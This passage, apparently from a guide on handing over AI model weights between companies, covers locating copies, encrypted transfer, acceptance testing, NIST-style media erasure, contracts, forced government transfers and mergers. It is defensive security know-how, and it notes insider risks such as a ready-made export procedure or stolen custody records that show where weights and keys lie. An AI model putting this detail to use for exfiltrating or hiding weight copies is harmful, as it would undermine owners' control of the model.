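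Two teams should search separately, because comparing their results gives a rough idea of what both missed. Suppose the first team finds ten copies and the second finds eight, with six in common. Together they have found 12. The second team found six of the first team's ten, or 60%, so its eight copies are probably about 60% of the total:

8 ÷ 0.6 = 13.3.

At least one copy is probably still missing, based on the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is unreliable with such small numbers, and it is too low if both teams rely on the same records, but it would justify a third search.

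### Preparing both sides

On 1 June the laboratory stops changing the model and computes the hashes. At one gigabyte per second, hashing takes about 33 minutes. The laboratory checks the hashes against its training records, then signs a manifest of all the model's files. Even a small bug fix after that creates a new version, which needs new signatures.

Meanwhile, an independent assessor visits the buyer's data centre and asks what will happen to the weights after they arrive. The buyer should switch off automatic backups for the servers that will receive them.

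The first machine to receive the files should also be isolated from the rest of the buyer's network. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to stay in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening. People then review whatever the screening flags. This is mainly meant to stop poisoned data and malicious prompts, but it also makes sense for a delivery of weights because the delivery usually includes programs. They concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

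Each company names a custodian and a deputy. Both need enough technical knowledge to understand what they sign and enough seniority to refuse. The SL5 draft would also require custodians to accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the job, so the company has to negotiate these restrictions before appointing them.

If the buyer were only licensing the model, more people would need defined roles. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner sets the conditions for releasing the key, another authority audits each release, and an operator runs the machines.

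### Moving and accepting the model

The buyer's hardware security module creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt something for the buyer, and a private key, which never leaves the module. The laboratory's custodian confirms the public key with the buyer's custodian in person, so that an impostor can't substitute a different one.

On 3 June two laboratory employees encrypt the model with a new, single-use key, write the encrypted files to disks and hash the files. At half a gigabyte per second, writing takes a little over an hour. A courier takes the sealed disks to the buyer, but the laboratory keeps the key.

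The buyer's custodian checks the seals on arrival, recomputes the hashes of the encrypted files and signs the receipt. The laboratory encrypts the decryption key with the buyer's public key and sends it only after the custodian has signed, so a thief who took the disks in transit could not decrypt the files. The buyer decrypts the model inside the isolated area and checks it against the original hashes. It keeps its long-term encryption keys in a hardware security module, as the security guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends.

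A matching hash doesn't prove that the model will run correctly on the buyer's chips and software. Before the transfer, the laboratory records the model's answers to a set of questions, and the buyer asks the same questions after installing the model. Different chips can produce slightly different results, so the two companies have to agree beforehand how much variation is acceptable.

A small experiment supports testing the model on questions with checkable answers. In *Catching broken open-weight quants before they ship*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran 50 prompts on each of four small models, one of which they had deliberately broken. The broken model wrote fluently, did not repeat itself and scored well on perplexity, a measure of how predictable its text was. But it got none of the factual questions right, while the other three got 80% or 90%. The experiment is weak evidence about frontier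 models because it tested only one artificial failure, but the check takes little effort. The buyer also looks for backdoors and compares the model with an earlier checkpoint.

The contract gives the buyer until 15 June to accept or reject the model. Without a deadline, the buyer could go on testing for months while both companies held complete copies. Once the buyer accepts, it opens its own service and the laboratory closes its own. The two custodians then go through the list of accounts together, closing each one and trying to log in with it afterwards. The buyer also replaces any password or key that the laboratory's staff used during the installation.

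### Destroying the old copies

Ordinary deletion may remove only the computer's record of where a file is stored. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a July 2025 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three methods for making data unrecoverable. "Clear" overwrites the storage that a user can reach, which defeats simple recovery tools. "Purge" makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but may leave the device usable. "Destroy" makes recovery just as infeasible and also ruins the device.

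Overwriting can miss data because many drives have spare capacity that users can't reach. The draft gives the example of a 1,024-gigabyte drive with only 900 gigabytes accessible. The other 124 gigabytes could contain 62 billion parameters, about 6% of the model. Those parameters would not make a working model, but the laboratory would still have left behind more than it promised. Repeated overwriting adds little protection, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against it.

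For the two encrypted backups, the laboratory can use cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key and leaving the encrypted data in place. This typically takes a fraction of a second. It also makes any unlisted copies of the encrypted backups unreadable, but it doesn't affect copies of the readable weights. On cloud storage it may be the only workable method, because customers can't reach the physical drives. Google Cloud has relied solely on cryptographic erasure to erase storage media since November 2025, according to Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage*.

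Destroying a key works only if the data was encrypted before it was stored and every copy of the key is destroyed, including any in a backup or with a third party. Keys are often encrypted with another key, and destroying that outer key is enough only if the inner one doesn't survive somewhere else. NIST published its final guidance in September 2025. The notice announcing it, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), lists among the changes a clarification of when companies may rely on keys they manage outside the storage device. The laboratory should find out who holds its keys before it signs the contract, because a cloud provider that manages them would have to erase them.

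The researcher's workstation fails the first condition. If the researcher saved the 4-bit version in March and the laboratory turned on disk encryption in April, unencrypted traces from March may remain on the drive, so the laboratory should destroy it. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against shredding or pulverising modern drives except for the least sensitive data, because the fragments can hold so much data. Burning or melting is safer. Microsoft nonetheless shreds or pulverises old drives from its Azure cloud, Infosec Institute reports.

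The laboratory also has to shut down the machines that were running the model. Before destroying anything, it should check whether a court or regulator has ordered it to preserve records. If one has, a third party could hold the encrypted copy while the buyer holds the key.

### Compressed and adapted versions

The contract has to define "copy" broadly enough to include versions whose files differ from the original's. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions clearly count. So does a version the laboratory has trained a little further for legal work, because most of its weights are almost the same as the original's. A new model trained on the original's answers is harder to classify. It contains none of the original weights but may reproduce much of what the buyer paid for, so the parties should decide in advance whether the laboratory may keep it.

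Good records make these versions easier to find. Sharif describes signed records for compressed models in a proposal on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. If the laboratory had made such a record each time it compressed the model, the searchers would have a list to work from.

A search program could look for unrecorded versions by sampling a few thousand numbers from every large file and comparing them with the model's weights, allowing for rounding. This should detect a compressed or lightly retrained copy but not an encrypted one.

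### Why a certificate cannot prove that no copy remains

After erasing a device, the laboratory fills in a certificate. The NIST draft lists what the certificate should record, including the serial number, the method and tool, how someone checked the result, and that person's name and signature. Blancco, which sells erasure software, reports that the final guidance calls for two checks, one that the erasure finished and another that the data are gone.

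Even if the laboratory certifies destruction honestly, the certificate covers only the devices it knew about. If the two search teams missed a thirteenth copy, the laboratory could correctly certify the destruction of the other 12 and still have a working model. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly point out that if a company loses track of devices before they reach the erasure site, its records show that it erased particular devices but not that it erased all of them.

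No inspection can rule out a surviving copy, because a two-terabyte drive fits in a drawer. The buyer can make one less likely by sending its own witness, comparing the certificates with the list of copies, and reading the logs to see where large files went. It is better still if the laboratory has kept the model encrypted since the day training ended, with one well-guarded key, because the buyer then has fewer readable copies to worry about.

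Both companies keep monitoring for a year. A server restored from an old backup can bring back a deleted model, so the laboratory repeats its search after 90 days and checks its storage bills for unexplained terabytes. When someone with access to the weights resigns, the laboratory also reviews more than the last month of their activity. The buyer does the same when a member of its installation team resigns.

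### What contracts, audits and penalties add

A contract can give the laboratory a financial reason to search properly for remaining copies of the weights. Suppose the price is $500 million and the buyer holds back $50 million for a year. If the buyer finds a copy the laboratory didn't report, the buyer keeps the $50 million. Holding money back works better than a promise to pay a penalty, because a laboratory that sells its best model may be close to bankruptcy. The amount should be a reasonable estimate of the buyer's loss, because courts in many countries won't enforce a sum meant only to punish.

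A harsh penalty could also encourage a cover-up. If the laboratory finds a forgotten backup in September and thinks there is a 10% chance that the buyer would ever learn of it, hiding it has an expected cost of:

10% × $50 million = $5 million.

Reporting the backup should therefore cost the laboratory much less than $5 million. The contract could charge nothing for a copy that the laboratory reports within a day and destroys in front of a witness, if the logs show that nobody used it.

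The buyer also needs a right to inspect the laboratory's systems, and the laboratory has to keep its logs long enough for an inspection to be useful. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* can help an auditor assess how a developer manages its models in general. For a handover, the auditor could pick several copies at random from the list and trace each one to its destruction. Such audits are good at exposing careless record-keeping but poor at finding a copy someone has deliberately hidden.

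### A forced transfer with three days' notice

Suppose instead that a government orders the laboratory to deliver a usable copy within 72 hours. The laboratory will probably keep its own copies, so it can postpone most of the search and all of the destruction. Copying and hashing take only a few hours. The rest of the time goes to finding the right people and agreeing on who will receive the weights.

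On the first day, the laboratory's lawyers study the order and, if they plan to challenge it, go to court. Engineers freeze and hash the model, and stop their systems from automatically deleting old logs. The laboratory names its custodian, asks the government to name one too, and prepares only what the order covers, which may not include earlier checkpoints or training code.

On the second day the custodians discuss where the weights will go, who will have access and whether the site makes automatic backups. A proper inspection is unlikely, but the laboratory can write down its questions and any refusal to answer them. Two employees encrypt the weights and write them to disks.

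On the third day, the laboratory delivers the encrypted disks early and the decryption key as late as the order allows. If a judge blocks the transfer that afternoon, before the key is delivered, the government has only a file it cannot read. An official signs for the disks and the key separately. If the official refuses to sign, two laboratory employees record the refusal.

This variant is based on reasoning alone, and it would go badly at a laboratory that had never practised it. A developer can prepare by keeping its list of copies of the weights up to date and rehearsing the export once a year with a harmless file. But a ready-made export procedure could also help an insider steal the weights, so the developer should store the instructions without the credentials needed to carry them out.

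### A merger in which the files stay put

When a model stays on the same servers after a merger, the handover is mainly a change of accounts, keys and authority, which is easier to overlook than a delivery of disks.

On closing day, the existing custodian should sign a new statement accepting custody of the weights on the buyer's behalf, even if her daily work won't change. Both companies recompute the hashes, so that if anyone later finds an altered file, they can tell whether the change came before or after the sale. The buyer's employees get access individually, each with a written reason.

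The buyer should encrypt the model again with an entirely new key, which takes a few hours, and then erase the old encrypted files. Changing only the outer key that protects the model's encryption key is almost instant, but a former administrator who had copied the encryption key could still decrypt an old backup. The buyer also needs to do the full search for copies, since the laboratory's former owners, contractors and hosting companies may still have some.

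### Cost, delay and a dangerous record

A procedure this long is expensive. If 20 people spend six weeks on it at $8,000 a week each, their time costs $960,000. An assessor, couriers and new equipment might bring the total to $1.5 million. For a model whose theft would cost its owner $100 million, the procedure would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of theft by 1.5 percentage points, but nobody has measured whether it would. For a model well behind the frontier, the parties could reasonably settle for the list, the hashes, encryption and closing old accounts.

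Delay is a stronger objection because models lose value quickly. The first four steps can happen between signing and closing, when the companies are often waiting for regulators. Customers need not lose service, since the laboratory's servers keep running until the buyer accepts the model. But a slow handover can also be less secure. If the laboratory is failing and its engineers are leaving every week, the buyer should move one encrypted copy to safety before finishing the paperwork.

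A thief who obtained the custody records, which list every copy, key and custodian, would know where to look and whom to bribe. But an intruder who has been inside the network for months may already know much of this, and without the records the defenders would know less than the intruder. The companies can limit the danger by storing the list of copy locations separately from the list of key locations, on computers with no internet connection, and by letting few people see both.

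Once an old copy is gone, the companies no longer need its exact location in the working list. But they should keep the hashes, signatures and access logs for years, because investigators may need them after the people who signed have left.
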